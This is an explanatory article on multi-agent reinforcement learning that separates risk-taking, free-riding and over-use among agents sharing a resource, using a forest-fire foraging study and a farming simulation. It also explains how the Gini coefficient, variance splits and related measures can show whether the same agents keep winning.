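# Risk-takers and free-riders: how to read unequal rewards among learning agents that share a resource

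## What risk-taking and free-riding mean when agents share a resource

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at the same time in one environment, and each agent's actions change the environment for the others. Researchers use such groups as simple models of people who share a fishery, a pasture or an irrigation canal.

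Agents that share a resource do not always earn equal rewards. In *Cooperative control of environmental extremes by artificial intelligent agents*, Sánchez-Fibla, Moulin-Frier and Solé (2022) simulated agents that gather food in a forest prone to fire, and found that a few earned much more than the rest. Because the others did not seem to suffer, the researchers suggested that the high earners were more "risk-takers" than "freeriders", but did not test this. The two labels are not alternatives, although the wording suggests they are. Explaining why requires some background on how the agents learn and what they share.

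### How the agents learn

Every agent goes round the same loop. As Barfuss, Flack and colleagues (2025), in *Collective cooperative intelligence*, describe it, the agent observes part of the environment, takes an action, observes the result and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the step it has just taken. The rule that turns observations into actions (strictly, into probabilities of actions) is the agent's policy. Training usually runs in episodes, stretches of play after which the environment resets, and over many episodes the agent adjusts its policy so as to collect more reward in the long run. Rewards that arrive later usually count for less, so the quantity the agent tries to raise is a discounted sum,

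r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a number between 0 and 1.

Q-learning, one of the oldest methods, shows what the adjustment involves. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of how much reward will follow if it takes action a in situation s. After each step it corrects the estimate, by a rule that Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives as

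Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there, and α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Suppose an agent values a step to the left at 2. It takes the step, picks a fruit worth 1, and reaches a situation where its best action has a value of 3. With γ at 0.9, the value of the step based on this experience is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7. With α at 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way from 2 to 3.7, which makes it 2.17.

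The rule uses only the agent's own reward, so the estimate still rises to 2.17 if that fruit was the last one within a neighbour's reach. An agent can therefore come to live at the expense of others without representing their loss. Since it has no motive to inspect, words like "free-rider" have to describe what the agent does and what follows from it.

An independent learner is an agent that trains its own policy in this way, on its own observations and rewards, and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Amato points out that any single-agent method can be used by letting each agent learn separately. The agents in *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) are independent learners that use a newer method, proximal policy optimization, which changes the policy directly in small steps. Each agent has its own policy and value estimates, and sees only its local observation and individual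 reward.

The drawback of this simplicity is that each agent's environment keeps changing as the others learn. According to *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), the same action in the same observed state may lead to different rewards and next states as the others update their policies, which researchers call the moving target problem. This matters when judging a high earner. An agent's reward may double halfway through training because its neighbours have learned to keep fires down, even if its own behaviour hasn't changed.

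### Individual and team reward

All of this assumes that each agent has its own reward, but much of the field uses a shared one. Amato defines cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning as the case in which all agents share a single, joint reward. An agent that idles through the whole episode then gets the same reward as its busiest teammate, so free-riding cannot show up in the rewards.

Individual rewards can't be recovered from the team total either. Rewards of 9, 2 and 1 add up to 12, but so do three rewards of 4, and *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (2026) accordingly treats combining rewards as irreversible. Researchers can instead compare the team's score with what it would have been without a given agent. Difference rewards, which *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) lists among the standard remedies, reward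 each agent by its marginal contribution to the team. If the team scores 12 with the idler and 12 without it, the idler gets nothing. The Shapley value, which *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) applies to teams of language models, averages an agent's marginal contribution over all the coalitions it could join, and also gives zero to an agent that has no effect.

When each agent receives its own reward, we can see the inequality directly but not its cause, which depends on what the agents share.

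### What is shared: taking and maintaining

Economists classify goods by two properties. Excludability is how easily someone can be kept from using the good, and subtractability is how much one person's use reduces what is left for others. A loaf of bread has both properties, so it is a private good. A theatre can turn people away, but one spectator's enjoyment of a play leaves no less for the rest. Fish in the sea are hard to fence off, and a fish caught by one person is no longer available to others, so a fishery is a common-pool resource. Street lighting is a public good because it has neither property: it shines on everyone, and using it doesn't diminish it.

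The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage fisheries, pastures and canals, showed that common-pool resources and public goods tend to occur together. In *An institutional approach to the study of self-organization and self-governance*, a chapter of her book *Governing the Commons* (1990), she separates the resource system from the units that people take out of it. The system is a stock, such as a fishing ground or a canal, and the units are a flow, such as tons of fish or cubic metres of water. Water on one farmer's field cannot also irrigate another's, but a repair to the canal benefits every farmer along it, including those who did not help with it.

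Suppose foragers pick fruit in a wood where fire can spread from tree to tree. The fruit is a common-pool resource. Some of the foragers keep gaps open between the trees so that a fire burns out early. These gaps are a shared structure, meaning an arrangement of the environment that many agents maintain and benefit from. The safety they provide is a public good, because a forager who shelters behind a gap does not use up any of that safety.

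Ostrom therefore divides the problems such a group faces into two classes. Appropriation problems concern the flow, or who takes how much, where and when. Provision problems concern the stock, including who builds it, who maintains it, and whether people draw on it faster than it can recover. The two interact, and she observes that users may refuse to do maintenance when disputes over appropriation become severe. But an agent can still behave well in one and badly in the other.

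### Free-riders

The modern idea of free-riding comes largely from the economist Mancur Olson. According to Ostrom's summary in *Reflections on the commons* (1990), his argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) rests on the premise that people have little incentive to help provide a collective good if nobody can exclude them from it afterwards. Ostrom finds the same incentive central to several well-known models of group failure. Either nobody provides the good because everyone waits for others to do it, or some provide it while others free-ride, and the group ends up with less of it than would be best.

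Suppose five foragers share the wood. A forager that does its share of gap-clearing loses 3 units of reward, but makes the wood safer, which is worth 1 unit to each of the five. If all five do their share, each gains 5 and loses 3, for a net reward of 2. If one stops, the four that still work get 1 each, and the one that stopped gets 4. If all stop, each gets 0. Whatever the others do, a forager gets 2 more by not working, yet all five are better off when everyone works than when nobody does.

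A free-rider is an agent that benefits from something shared but contributes less than its share to providing it. The person judging chooses what counts as "its share", and an equal split is only the simplest baseline.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes free-riding from the free-rider problem. If nobody contributes and the good is never produced, there is a free-rider problem but no free-riding. Free-riding occurs only when enough others contribute to keep the good going. So a well-maintained shared structure is poor evidence that no one is free-riding on it. In the burning forest example above, the free-rider earns four times what the others earn while four-fifths of the gaps are still open.

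### Over-users

An over-user takes so much of a common-pool resource that the others are left with less. Economists call such an effect of one agent's behaviour on others' rewards an externality. In *Reformulating the Commons*, Ostrom expects harmful externalities wherever the resource units are valuable and many people want them.

*Reflections on the commons* illustrates over-use with two herders who share a meadow. If each grazes no more than half the animals the meadow can feed, each makes a profit of 10. If both graze as many as they like, each makes nothing. If only one holds back, that herder ends at −1 and the other at 11. The over-user gains 1 unit compared with mutual restraint and reduces the other's profit by 11. Somebody who saw only the final profits might well admire the over-user's skill, but 11 of the 12 units between them are the other herder's loss.

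Learning agents readily overuse a shared resource. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), independent learners collect apples. The apples grow back faster when more uncollected apples are nearby, and a patch with none left stays bare for the rest of the episode. Once the agents had learned to harvest well, they stripped the patches. At the low point, they gathered less than half as many apples per episode as at the start of training, when they moved at random.

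Whether those agents were also free-riding depends on whether restraint counts as a contribution. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it can, since a person may contribute to a public good by giving something up, as in military service, or by holding back, as in limiting pollution. On that view, nobody free-rides when all the agents rush for the fruit, because nobody is holding back for anyone else to exploit. But a single agent that strips the trees while its neighbours leave some fruit to regrow is both a risk-taker and a free-rider. In the wood with gaps, risk-taking and free-riding can be clearly distinguished, because clearing a gap and picking a fruit are different acts that one can count separately.

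An agent can also take a lot without over-using the resource. Ostrom mentions irrigation systems in which the excess water taken by farmers near the head of the canal later flows to the farmers below, so restraint at the top may not increase the total yield. Similarly, a forager can earn a large income from fruit nobody else would have reached without reducing anyone else's income.

### Risk-takers

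The third label concerns the agent's own rewards. A risk-taker accepts a wider spread of outcomes, including losses, for the chance of a higher reward. Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues used the word for agents that move across the grid to collect more, but moving around is not necessarily risky. An agent that roams and collects 30 units in every episode has taken no real risk. One that collects 30 in half the episodes and loses 6 in the rest averages 12, and is a risk-taker compared with a neighbour that makes a steady 10.

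Perolat and colleagues give their agents the objective of maximizing an expected sum of rewards, which does not depend on how widely the actual sums vary around it. Such a learner will settle on whichever policy has the higher average, however variable its rewards, so saying that it "accepts" risk should not suggest that it prefers risk.

### Why one agent can wear two labels

Each label depends on a different question: whether the agent bears extra risk, whether it contributes to upkeep, or whether it leaves the others with less. Answering yes to one does not determine the answers to the other two.

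In an example with invented figures, four foragers live in the wood. Picking fruit close to home brings 10 units an episode, and doing a share of the upkeep subtracts 3. Roaming over open ground adds 22 in a good episode and subtracts 12 in a bad one. Good and bad episodes are equally likely, so roaming adds 5 on average.

| Forager | Extra risk borne | Upkeep done | Good episode | Bad episode | Average | Label |
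|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A roams and clears its share of gaps | yes | yes | 29 | −5 | 12 | risk-taker |
| B roams and clears none | yes | no | 32 | −2 | 15 | risk-taker and free-rider |
| C stays home and clears its share | no | yes | 7 | 7 | 7 | neither |
| D stays home and clears none | no | no | 10 | 10 | 10 | free-rider |

B earns the most, 8 units more than C. Roaming accounts for 5 of those units and not doing its share of the work accounts for the other 3, so calling B a risk-taker is true but incomplete. Ranking the foragers by average reward also doesn't separate those that do their share from those that don't, because A does its share and earns more than D, which doesn't.

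Any of the four agents could be over-using the shared resource, and the table would not show it. B's extra fruit may come from far trees that the others never visit, or from trees that C would have reached an hour later, and B's rewards would be the same in both cases.

To call a high earner a risk-taker and clear it of the other two charges, as the forest study suggested, one needs to make four checks:

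1. Lasting inequality. The same agents have to come out ahead again and again. A measure such as the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all earn the same, gives the size of the gap in one episode, and a lucky episode can produce a large one.
2. Cost to others. The rewards of the remaining agents have to be no lower than they would be without the high earner, or with a typical agent in its place.
3. Contribution. The high earner has to do its share of keeping up whatever structure it profits from.
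4. Risk borne. Its own rewards have to vary more than those of its neighbours, with real losses among them, and the losses have to fall on the agent itself.

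## The forest-fire experiment in which a few agents earned far more

Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues wanted to know whether a group of learning agents could bring extreme events under control, and they chose fire because it comes in bursts of widely varying size. The unequal rewards were a side observation. The rules of the simulated forest explain a good deal about how they could arise.

### The forest and its rules

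The forest is a grid in which each cell is either bare or holds a tree. At every step, a bare cell may grow a tree, and a tree may catch fire by itself, with about a tenth of the chance that a bare cell grows one. Fire spreads only to trees in the four cells that share a side with the burning tree's cell.

The agents eat fruit from the trees. An agent gets a small reward for eating a fruit and a large penalty for standing in a burning cell. At each step it chooses one of four actions, including moving and cutting down a tree. Cutting down trees keeps fires smaller by removing fuel, but it also leaves the group with less to eat.

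Thirty agents, all independent learners, share a grid of 10 by 10 cells. The grid wraps around, so an agent that walks off the right-hand edge comes back on the left. This removes one source of inequality, because no agent can gain an advantage from being at an edge or corner. Each agent sees a window of 7 by 7 cells, which is 49 of the 100, so about half of the other agents are usually in view. Training ran for 16,000 episodes.

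### From herding to a chessboard

Early in training, the agents herd together. A herd on cleared ground is safe from fire but has little to eat. Later the agents stop herding, and the forest looks like a chessboard, with trees on the black squares and gaps on the white ones. This lets the agents keep a large stock of trees and still suppress large fires, which Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues call ecological engineering.

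Fire cannot cross the chessboard because every tree has a gap on each of its four sides and fire does not spread diagonally. A tree that catches fire burns alone, so the forest loses one tree out of 50.

No arrangement with this protection holds more trees than the chessboard's 50. The grid can be divided into 50 pairs of adjacent cells, and each pair can hold at most one tree because two would touch.

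The pattern also suits an agent that learns only from its own reward. In a gap, the agent stands on ground that cannot burn and has fruit on all four sides. The gap also keeps its neighbours' trees from catching fire, but the agent doesn't need to take that into account.

Agents have to keep cutting to hold the gaps open, because trees grow back. If each gap has a 0.08 chance of regrowing a tree per step, a perfect chessboard pattern with 50 gaps gains four unwanted trees per step on average. Thirty agents can keep up if each cuts a tree about once every seven or eight steps. At a regrowth chance of 0.04, one cut per agent every 15 steps is enough.

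The cooperation collapses under some conditions, and this arithmetic suggests two reasons. If trees grow back faster than the agents can reach and cut them, the gaps in the chessboard close and fires spread again. If fires are very rare, an agent that cuts a tree loses fruit at once and seldom gets anything in return, so it has little reason to learn to cut.

### What the chessboard score measures

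The researchers score the forest by how closely it resembles a chessboard. A perfect pattern scores 1, an empty or completely full grid scores 0.5, and the best score they report is 0.92. The share of cells that match the nearest perfect chessboard would also give 1 for a perfect pattern and 0.5 for an empty or full grid. A full grid matches on the 50 cells that should have trees but not on the 50 that should be empty, and an empty grid does the reverse.

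On this reading, a score of 0.92 means that 8 out of 100 cells are wrong, but it does not show which ones. The table below compares several forests and lists the largest fire one burning tree could start in each.

| Forest | Trees | Score | Largest fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full grid | 100 | 0.5 | 100 trees |
| Alternate rows of trees and gaps | 50 | 0.5 | 10 trees |
| Perfect chessboard | 50 | 1 | 1 tree |
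| Chessboard with 8 trees missing | 42 | 0.92 | 1 tree |
| Chessboard with 8 gaps overgrown, far apart | 58 | 0.92 | 5 trees |
| Chessboard with 8 gaps overgrown, in one block | 58 | 0.92 | 24 trees |

An overgrown gap joins the four trees around it into a clump of five. If the 8 overgrown gaps lie within one block of 4 by 4 cells, their clumps merge into one clump of 24 trees. The agents that live there could lose most of their food in one fire and be caught in it, even though the score for the whole forest is the same as in a forest with only a few trees missing.

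If one agent neglected the gaps where it foraged, the damage would be local, and the chessboard score, an average over 100 cells, could remain close to its best value. A high score is therefore good evidence that the group as a whole keeps up the shared structure, but weak evidence about any individual, including a high earner.

### Why moving pays

An agent can eat a fruit only by moving onto the tree that bears it. Eating the fruit leaves the tree standing, so an agent can live on fruit without cutting down trees. But moving from bare ground onto a tree exposes the agent to fire, and on a chessboard every tree it visits carries this risk.

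The high earners were a minority that accepted this risk and moved across the grid to collect more, so Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues called them "risk-takers".

As a rough calculation, suppose each tree catches fire with a chance of 0.005 per step, and an agent spends one step on a tree to eat its fruit. If the trees form a perfect chessboard pattern, only the tree the agent is standing on can burn it, so the agent loses 0.005 times the penalty on average. The visit is worthwhile as long as the penalty is less than 200 times the reward for a fruit. An agent that has learned to avoid trees altogether, perhaps after a few early burns, may therefore be missing a lot of reward.

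If the gap next to the tree has grown over, the tree belongs to a clump of five, and a fire in any of them can reach the agent. This makes the agent's risk about five times as high, so the visit is worthwhile only if the penalty is less than about 40 times the reward. A mover therefore benefits more from the upkeep of the gaps than an agent that stays on bare ground.

The mover can benefit from the gaps without helping to keep them open. It takes one action per step, so it can't cut while it moves. If it reaches a gap where a tree has sprouted, it can eat the fruit and walk on without cutting the tree. But an agent that travels also passes more overgrown gaps than one that stays at home, so it might cut more of them. Either is possible, and only a count of each agent's cuts would show which happened.

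The size of the risk is also uncertain, because the preprint's main text and captions disagree about the chance of fire, which is either 0.005 or 0.008. At 0.005, visiting an isolated tree stops being worthwhile when the penalty reaches 200 times the reward, but at 0.008 the threshold is 125 times. The length of an episode is also unclear, at either 500 or 700 steps. Depending on which values are right, an agent can expect between 2.5 (0.005 × 500) and 5.6 (0.008 × 700) fires per tree in an episode.

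The preprint is similarly inconsistent about the best result, placing it both at a regrowth chance of 0.06 with a fire chance of 0.006 and at 0.04 with 0.004. The ratio of the two chances is 10 in both cases, but the agents have to clear 50% more trees at 0.06 than at 0.04.

Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues published the final version in the *Journal of the Royal Society Interface* in 2024. Its abstract is lightly reworded but reports the same main result, a strategy that keeps biomass high and suppresses large fires. Neither abstract mentions unequal rewards. For rerunning the experiment, the journal article and its supplement, which the preprint does not include, are the better source of parameters.

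### What the "risk-takers" passage leaves untested

In their preprint, Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues defend the high earners on the grounds that the other agents did not seem to suffer. But they do not say how many high earners there were or report individual agents' rewards. They also did not remove the high earners to see whether the rest would do better, which is the idea behind a replacement test, so two kinds of harm could have gone unnoticed.

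When an agent eats a fruit, the others have to wait until the tree bears another. This wouldn't affect them if nobody else had wanted that fruit, but the forest is crowded. If the 30 agents stood in 30 of the 50 gaps at random, only about one tree in 50 would have no agent next to it. So almost every fruit that a mover takes is one step away from another agent.

However, an agent close to a fruit may not be about to eat it, so whether the mover's large income is harmless or over-use depends on how cautious its neighbours are. If the agents in the gaps have learned to stay off the trees, most of the fruit around them would go uneaten, so the mover deprives them of nothing. If they do step out now and then, the mover takes some fruit they would have eaten.

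The loss would also be hard to see, because many agents share it. Suppose five movers each collect 20 more fruits than usual in an episode, all of which the other 25 agents would otherwise have eaten. Those 25 lose 4 fruits each. If their harvest already varies by 5 or 10 fruits from one episode to the next, nobody would notice the loss by looking at the rewards.

The other possible harm concerns the gaps, which fill in if no agent tends them. If the regrowth chance is 0.08 per step, an untended gap has about a 57% chance of filling within 10 steps (1 − 0.92¹⁰). At a regrowth chance of 0.04, the probability is about 34%. An agent that stops cutting and still finds a chessboard wherever it goes is relying on other agents to reopen the gaps within a few steps.

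If a few agents stop cutting, the others may have only a little more work. With four new trees to clear per step, 30 agents each have to cut once every 7.5 steps. If five of them stop, the remaining 25 each have to cut once every 6.25 steps, which is 20% more work. The five would still be free-riders, even though the chessboard can survive this.

So the evidence supports part of the label. The high earners moved more, and moving onto trees exposes an agent to fire, so they probably took more risk than the agents that stayed put. We would need their individual rewards to know whether they were burned as a result. The claim that they were not free-riders is a conjecture without a record of which agents cut which trees.

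### Farmers and cheaters in the group's next experiment

The three researchers later took part in an experiment in which agents can learn to farm, and free-riding is an explicit part of the explanation there. Hamon, Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergence of Agriculture in an Artificial Society of Reinforcement Learning Agents* that "cheaters", agents that free-ride on others' cultivation, prevent larger groups from farming. Hamon, the lead researcher, had already studied farming agents in a doctoral thesis, *Towards open-ended dynamics in Artificial Life and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which treats them as an example of agents that change their environment to their own advantage.

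The world is larger than the forest, with 30 by 30 cells, a pool of water in the middle and three kinds of plant. The crop can yield the largest reward, but a weed that yields nothing crowds it out. A wild plant grows at random and yields a modest reward without care. Agents can move, carry water and seeds, drop them, harvest plants and protect the cells around them. They are independent learners too, and each sees an area of 11 by 11 cells.

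Seasons last 20 steps. The crop and the weed grow in summer, scatter their seeds during its last ten steps and die when winter comes. A training run has a million episodes of 1,024 steps, which leaves room for 25 full years in each episode. (One passage of the paper puts it at 40, which does not fit the length of the seasons.)

The reward for harvesting a crop plant makes it clear what a cheater could gain. Before the cost of harvesting, it is

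R = (1 + W) / (1 + exp[−ξ(g − 1)])

where g is the plant's growth, from 0 to 1, W is the number of steps for which its cell has been watered that season, and ξ sets how sharply the value rises with growth. For a fully grown plant, g is 1 and the denominator is 2. Without water the plant is worth 0.5, half as much as a wild plant, which is worth 1. After ten watered steps it is worth 5.5.

Most of the value of a good crop therefore comes from the watering, but the agent that harvests it gets the whole reward. If one agent carries water to a plant and another harvests it, the second collects 5.5 and the first gets nothing for its time.

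Small groups still learned to farm. In one run, four agents first lived on wild plants and later began to weed around the crop. After about 500,000 episodes they moved little and watered a lot. They weeded in summer and spread water and seeds in winter. Agents learned to farm only when wild plants were scarce and they gave enough weight to later rewards. In the successful runs the discount factor γ was 0.999, so a reward one year (40 steps) away kept 96% of its value. With a γ of 0.9 it would keep about 1.5%, and there would be little point in sowing.

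Once the agents started farming, they continued even when the researchers made wild plants abundant again. Farming did not appear in groups of more than about five agents. That limit rose to about ten if the agents began each episode where they had ended the last one.

#### How strong is the evidence for cheaters?

Hamon and colleagues attribute the failure of larger groups to cheating. Their evidence is the amount of crop, watering, weeding and foraging for different numbers of agents. For each activity, they report the maximum over agents, which doesn't show how the agents divided the work. The maximum for watering is 40 whether one agent waters 40 times and the other three never do, or all four water 40 times each.

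Where farming fails, the maximum is more informative, because a low value means that even the busiest agent watered little, which left little cultivated crop for others to exploit. In the terms introduced earlier, this is a free-rider problem without free-riding at the end of training. Cheaters may have caused it earlier in training, if some agents tried to farm, lost their harvest to others and learned to give up. Confirming this would require following individual agents through training to see whose rewards fell after they watered.

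Over-use or difficulty in learning could produce the same outcome without any agent shirking. Hamon and colleagues note that the crop needs protection from over-harvesting as well as from weeds. Plants scatter seeds only at the end of summer, so agents that harvest early can leave too little seed for the next year. This becomes more likely with more agents on the same land, even if every one of them also carries water. Learning is also harder in a larger group because each agent has more neighbours whose behaviour keeps changing.

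The researchers then let agents reproduce. An agent whose total reward reached an upper threshold gained a copy with the same policy in the next episode, and one whose total fell to a lower threshold disappeared. Under conditions that favoured farming, the population grew to the maximum of 32, and the agents kept farming. The researchers conclude that this copying, which they treat as a simple form of social learning, acts as a "firewall" against cheaters.

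It is not obvious why copying should help. The rule copies any agent that earns enough, including cheaters, so if cheaters earned more than farmers in the same group, they would reach the threshold first and multiply faster. Perhaps copying helps because it quickly fills the population with agents that already know how to farm, so that no farmer has to support many others. Or perhaps the cheaters did not earn more. These explanations imply different readings of a high reward, and deciding between them would require the rewards of farmers and cheaters in the same episodes.

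Hamon and colleagues also wrote a small mathematical model without learning, in which part of the population farms and the rest forages. It has an explicit payoff for each way of life. With the parameter values they used, a farmer's payoff minus a forager's is

s(P₃) − 0.6 P₁ − 0.54 P₂ − 0.7

where P₁, P₂ and P₃ are the shares of land under crop, weeds and wild plants. The term s(P₃) is the forager's cost of searching for wild plants, which rises as they become scarce. The other two costs, 0.54 P₂ and 0.7, are the farmer's expenses for weeding and for improving the conditions in which the crop grows.

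The minus sign in front of P₁ means that foragers get more out of each unit of crop than farmers do, even though they put nothing into growing it. Farming wins only when the effort of searching for wild food is great enough to outweigh everything else. No mixture of the two is stable, so the population ends up with either all farmers or no farmers. The model therefore cannot represent a lasting minority of free-riding foragers among farmers, which a comparison with the high earners in the forest would require.

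The main text on the learning agents does not report how rewards were distributed among them, so readers can't tell from it whether a few farmers, or a few cheaters, earned far more than the rest. The simulation does compute each agent's total reward in the reproduction runs, because the rule compares it with the two thresholds. Listing those totals beside each agent's counts of watering, weeding and harvesting would show whether the agents that did the least work earned the most.

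## Measuring the inequality and separating luck from lasting difference

An agent that earns four times as much as its neighbours in one episode may be a better forager, or it may have started beside the ripest trees. The first check is whether it keeps earning more in other episodes. Checking this requires measuring how unequal the rewards are and how much of the inequality stays with the same agents from one episode to the next.

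### The Gini coefficient

The Gini coefficient is the average gap between two agents' rewards, divided by twice the average reward. For N agents with rewards x₁ to x_N and mean x̄,

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2N² x̄)

Suppose 27 of 30 agents earn 10 in an episode and the other 3 earn 40, so the mean is 13. Only pairs of one high earner and one low earner have a gap. There are 81 such pairs, each with a gap of 30, and the sum counts each pair twice, so the sum is 4,860. Dividing by 2 × 900 × 13 = 23,400 gives a Gini of 0.21.

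Some researchers replace N² with N(N − 1), so that a group in which one agent earns everything scores exactly 1. With 30 agents the difference is small (0.215 instead of 0.208). With two agents, one of which earns everything, the score is 1 instead of 0.5, so anyone comparing small groups of different sizes should check which formula each study used.

Negative rewards cause more trouble, and agents penalized for being burned can easily end an episode below zero. *The Gini coefficient and the case of negative values* (De Battisti, Porro and Vernizzi, 2019) explains that when some rewards are negative, the coefficient can exceed 1 and no longer measures how concentrated the rewards are. If 27 agents earn −1 and 3 earn 20, the Gini is 1.7. If the 27 earn −2 instead, it is 9.9, mostly because the mean has fallen almost to zero.

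Two common remedies are to count negative values as zero or to leave them out. De Battisti and colleagues prove that counting them as zero can only lower the coefficient, and that leaving them out lowers it at least as much. In both of these examples, counting the losses as zero gives 0.9. Leaving out the losing agents, whose losses a judge would want to know about, gives 0 because the three remaining agents all earn the same.

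Even when all rewards are positive, the Gini depends on where the designer set zero on the reward scale. If every agent in the first example received an extra 10 per episode, the gaps between them would stay the same but the Gini would fall from 0.21 to 0.12. It is safer to calculate the Gini for something with a natural zero, such as fruit eaten, and to report burns separately.

### Fixed and rotating winners

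The Gini does not depend on which agents are on top. To find out whether they are always the same ones, one has to follow each agent over many episodes and split the variance of the rewards. If xᵢₜ is agent i's reward in episode t, x̄ᵢ is its average over T episodes and x̄ is the average over everyone, then

(1/NT) Σᵢ Σₜ (xᵢₜ − x̄)² = (1/N) Σᵢ (x̄ᵢ − x̄)² + (1/NT) Σᵢ Σₜ (xᵢₜ − x̄ᵢ)²

The left side is the total variance. The first term on the right is the variance between agents, which comes from differences in their long-run averages. The second is the variance within agents, which comes from each agent's fluctuations around its own average.

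In the example, 27 agents are 3 below the mean and 3 are 27 above it, so the variance in each episode is (27 × 9 + 3 × 729) / 30 = 81. If the same three agents always win, each agent's reward stays the same across episodes, and all of the variance is between agents. If the top places rotate evenly, each agent wins once in ten episodes and earns 9 × 10 + 40 = 130 in total. The long-run averages are equal, so all of the variance is within agents.

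| Who wins over ten episodes | Gini of one episode | Gini of the ten-episode totals | Variance between agents | Variance within agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same three agents | 0.21 | 0.21 | 81 | 0 |
| Each agent once | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 81 |
| Three agents drawn at random each time | 0.21 | about 0.11 | about 8 | about 73 |

The three cases look identical in any single episode. Averaging the one-episode Gini over thousands of episodes doesn't distinguish them either, because it is 0.21 in every episode. Telling them apart requires adding up each agent's rewards across episodes before computing the Gini.

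Episodes that are good or bad for every agent can distort the split of the variance. If all the agents earn 20 in one episode and 10 in the next, the variance is 25 and all of it lies within agents, although no agent ever earned more than another. Subtracting each episode's average from the rewards before splitting the variance removes this effect.

### Who is unequal, and by how much

*Beyond Scalar Welfare* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, for the 2026 AAMAS conference on multi-agent systems) argues that single-number indices such as the Gini mix up who is unequal with how much. The group above has the same mean (13) and Gini (0.21) as a group in which 15 agents earn 18.4 and 15 earn 7.6, but the first has a small elite and the second has equal numbers of high and low earners.

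Their alternative starts from a tolerance band around the mean. An agent's excess eᵢ is the distance by which its reward falls outside the band, above or below:

eᵢ = max(0, |xᵢ − x̄| − τx̄)

where τ sets the width of the band. The share of agents with any excess shows how many are affected, and the list of excesses shows which ones and how badly. The summary score, which Nguyen and colleagues call the Minimum Reallocation of Excess, is

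H = ½ Σᵢ |eᵢ − ē|

where ē is the average excess. It is the smallest amount of excess that would have to change hands for all agents to have the same amount.

With τ at 0.5, the band runs from 6.5 to 19.5. In the group with the elite, three agents each exceed its upper limit by 20.5, and H is about 55. In the divided group, nobody is outside the band and H is 0. These results depend heavily on the band's width. With τ at 0.2, it runs from 10.4 to 15.6, and all 30 agents in the group with the elite fall outside it, 27 of them by only 0.4.

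The score has a more serious fault. It treats excess above and below the mean alike, so it is 0 whenever all agents are equally far from the mean. If two agents earn 20 and two earn nothing, the score is 0, while the Gini is 0.5. If one rich agent then gives 5 to a poor one, the rewards become 20, 15, 5 and 0, and with τ at 0 the score rises to 5. This contradicts the paper's proposition that such equalizing transfers never raise the score. Scoring the excess above and below the mean separately, which the paper suggests for ease of interpretation, would avoid the problem in this example.

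H also does not distinguish fixed from rotating winners, because it stays the same if the agents swap rewards. Recording the list of excesses for every episode does distinguish them. For example, an agent above the band in 90 of 100 episodes is a lasting high earner.

Nguyen and colleagues also trained agents under a limit on H in two games. In one, ten agents collect items and grow bigger and faster as they collect more. In the other, four agents share a single server. They report that H fell by about 20% to 60% while total reward stayed about the same or rose slightly.

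The server game also shows that rewards can be nearly equal because the whole group is doing badly. Independent learners kept the server busy 99% of the time, but on average the most successful agent had 90% of the server's time and the least successful had none. Another method, WQMIX, looked much fairer, with an H of 0.05 compared with 20 for the independent learners, but it kept the server busy only 35% of the time, and no agent had more than about 11% of the server's time. When the researchers added their limit to WQMIX, use of the server rose to 78% and H rose to 9. A low inequality score should therefore always be read alongside the group's total reward and the reward of its worst-off agent.

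### Why identical learners end up in different roles

Lasting differences can develop from chance even among agents with the same learning rule, abilities and reward function. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault (2026) trained small language models to play cooperative games, and explain that random starting weights determine which agent drifts towards which role. Their training method then strengthens whatever behaviour first scores above average. In the forest, an agent that finds plenty of fruit on its first long walk will walk more and get better at it.

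Crowding can turn small differences like these into fixed roles. In a market entry game, each player either stays out for a fixed payoff or enters for a payoff that falls as more players enter. Suppose the payoff is 10 for staying out and 10 + 2(3.5 − m) for entering, where m is the number who enter. With three entrants, each earns 11. If a fourth joins, all four earn 9. Once three players always enter, none of the others can gain by joining them, although each would prefer to be one of the three.

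Duffy and Hopkins (2004), in *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games*, prove that simple reinforcement learners end up in this kind of arrangement with probability one, with some agents always entering and the rest always staying out, at least when the capacity (3.5 here) is not a whole number. Each learner keeps one score for entering and one for staying out, and adds each payoff to the score of the action it took. Its probability of entering is the entry score divided by the sum of the two scores. The game also has an equilibrium in which everyone enters with the same probability, but it is unstable. If one agent happens to enter more often, the others gain less from entering and do so less often, which raises the first agent's payoff from entering.

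Crowding explains why roles become fixed, but it doesn't easily explain a large gap. In the entry game, entrants earn only 1 more than the rest because a larger premium would attract another entrant. If 3 of 30 agents keep earning 40 while the others earn 10, crowding can explain the gap only if a fourth agent joining them would eliminate the whole premium of 30. Otherwise, some of the low earners have failed to learn a policy that would earn them more, or something prevents them from using it.

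The sorting can also take a long time. Duffy and Hopkins had groups of people play the game for 100 rounds. Players who saw only their own payoffs didn't come close to fixed roles until towards the end, and telling players the number of entrants made little difference. Players who saw what every individual did sorted themselves much sooner, which the learning models had not predicted.

Total reward can level off while learners' roles are still changing. *On a PDE model for Learning in Stochastic Market Entry Games* (Bou Dagher, Perepelitsa and Zatorska, 2026) derives an equation for how the learners' tendencies to enter spread out over time. In its model, the average number of entrants approaches the market's capacity faster than individuals sort into those that enter and those that don't. A researcher who measures as soon as total reward flattens may therefore see the winners rotate, even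 though the same learners would have kept winning after more training.

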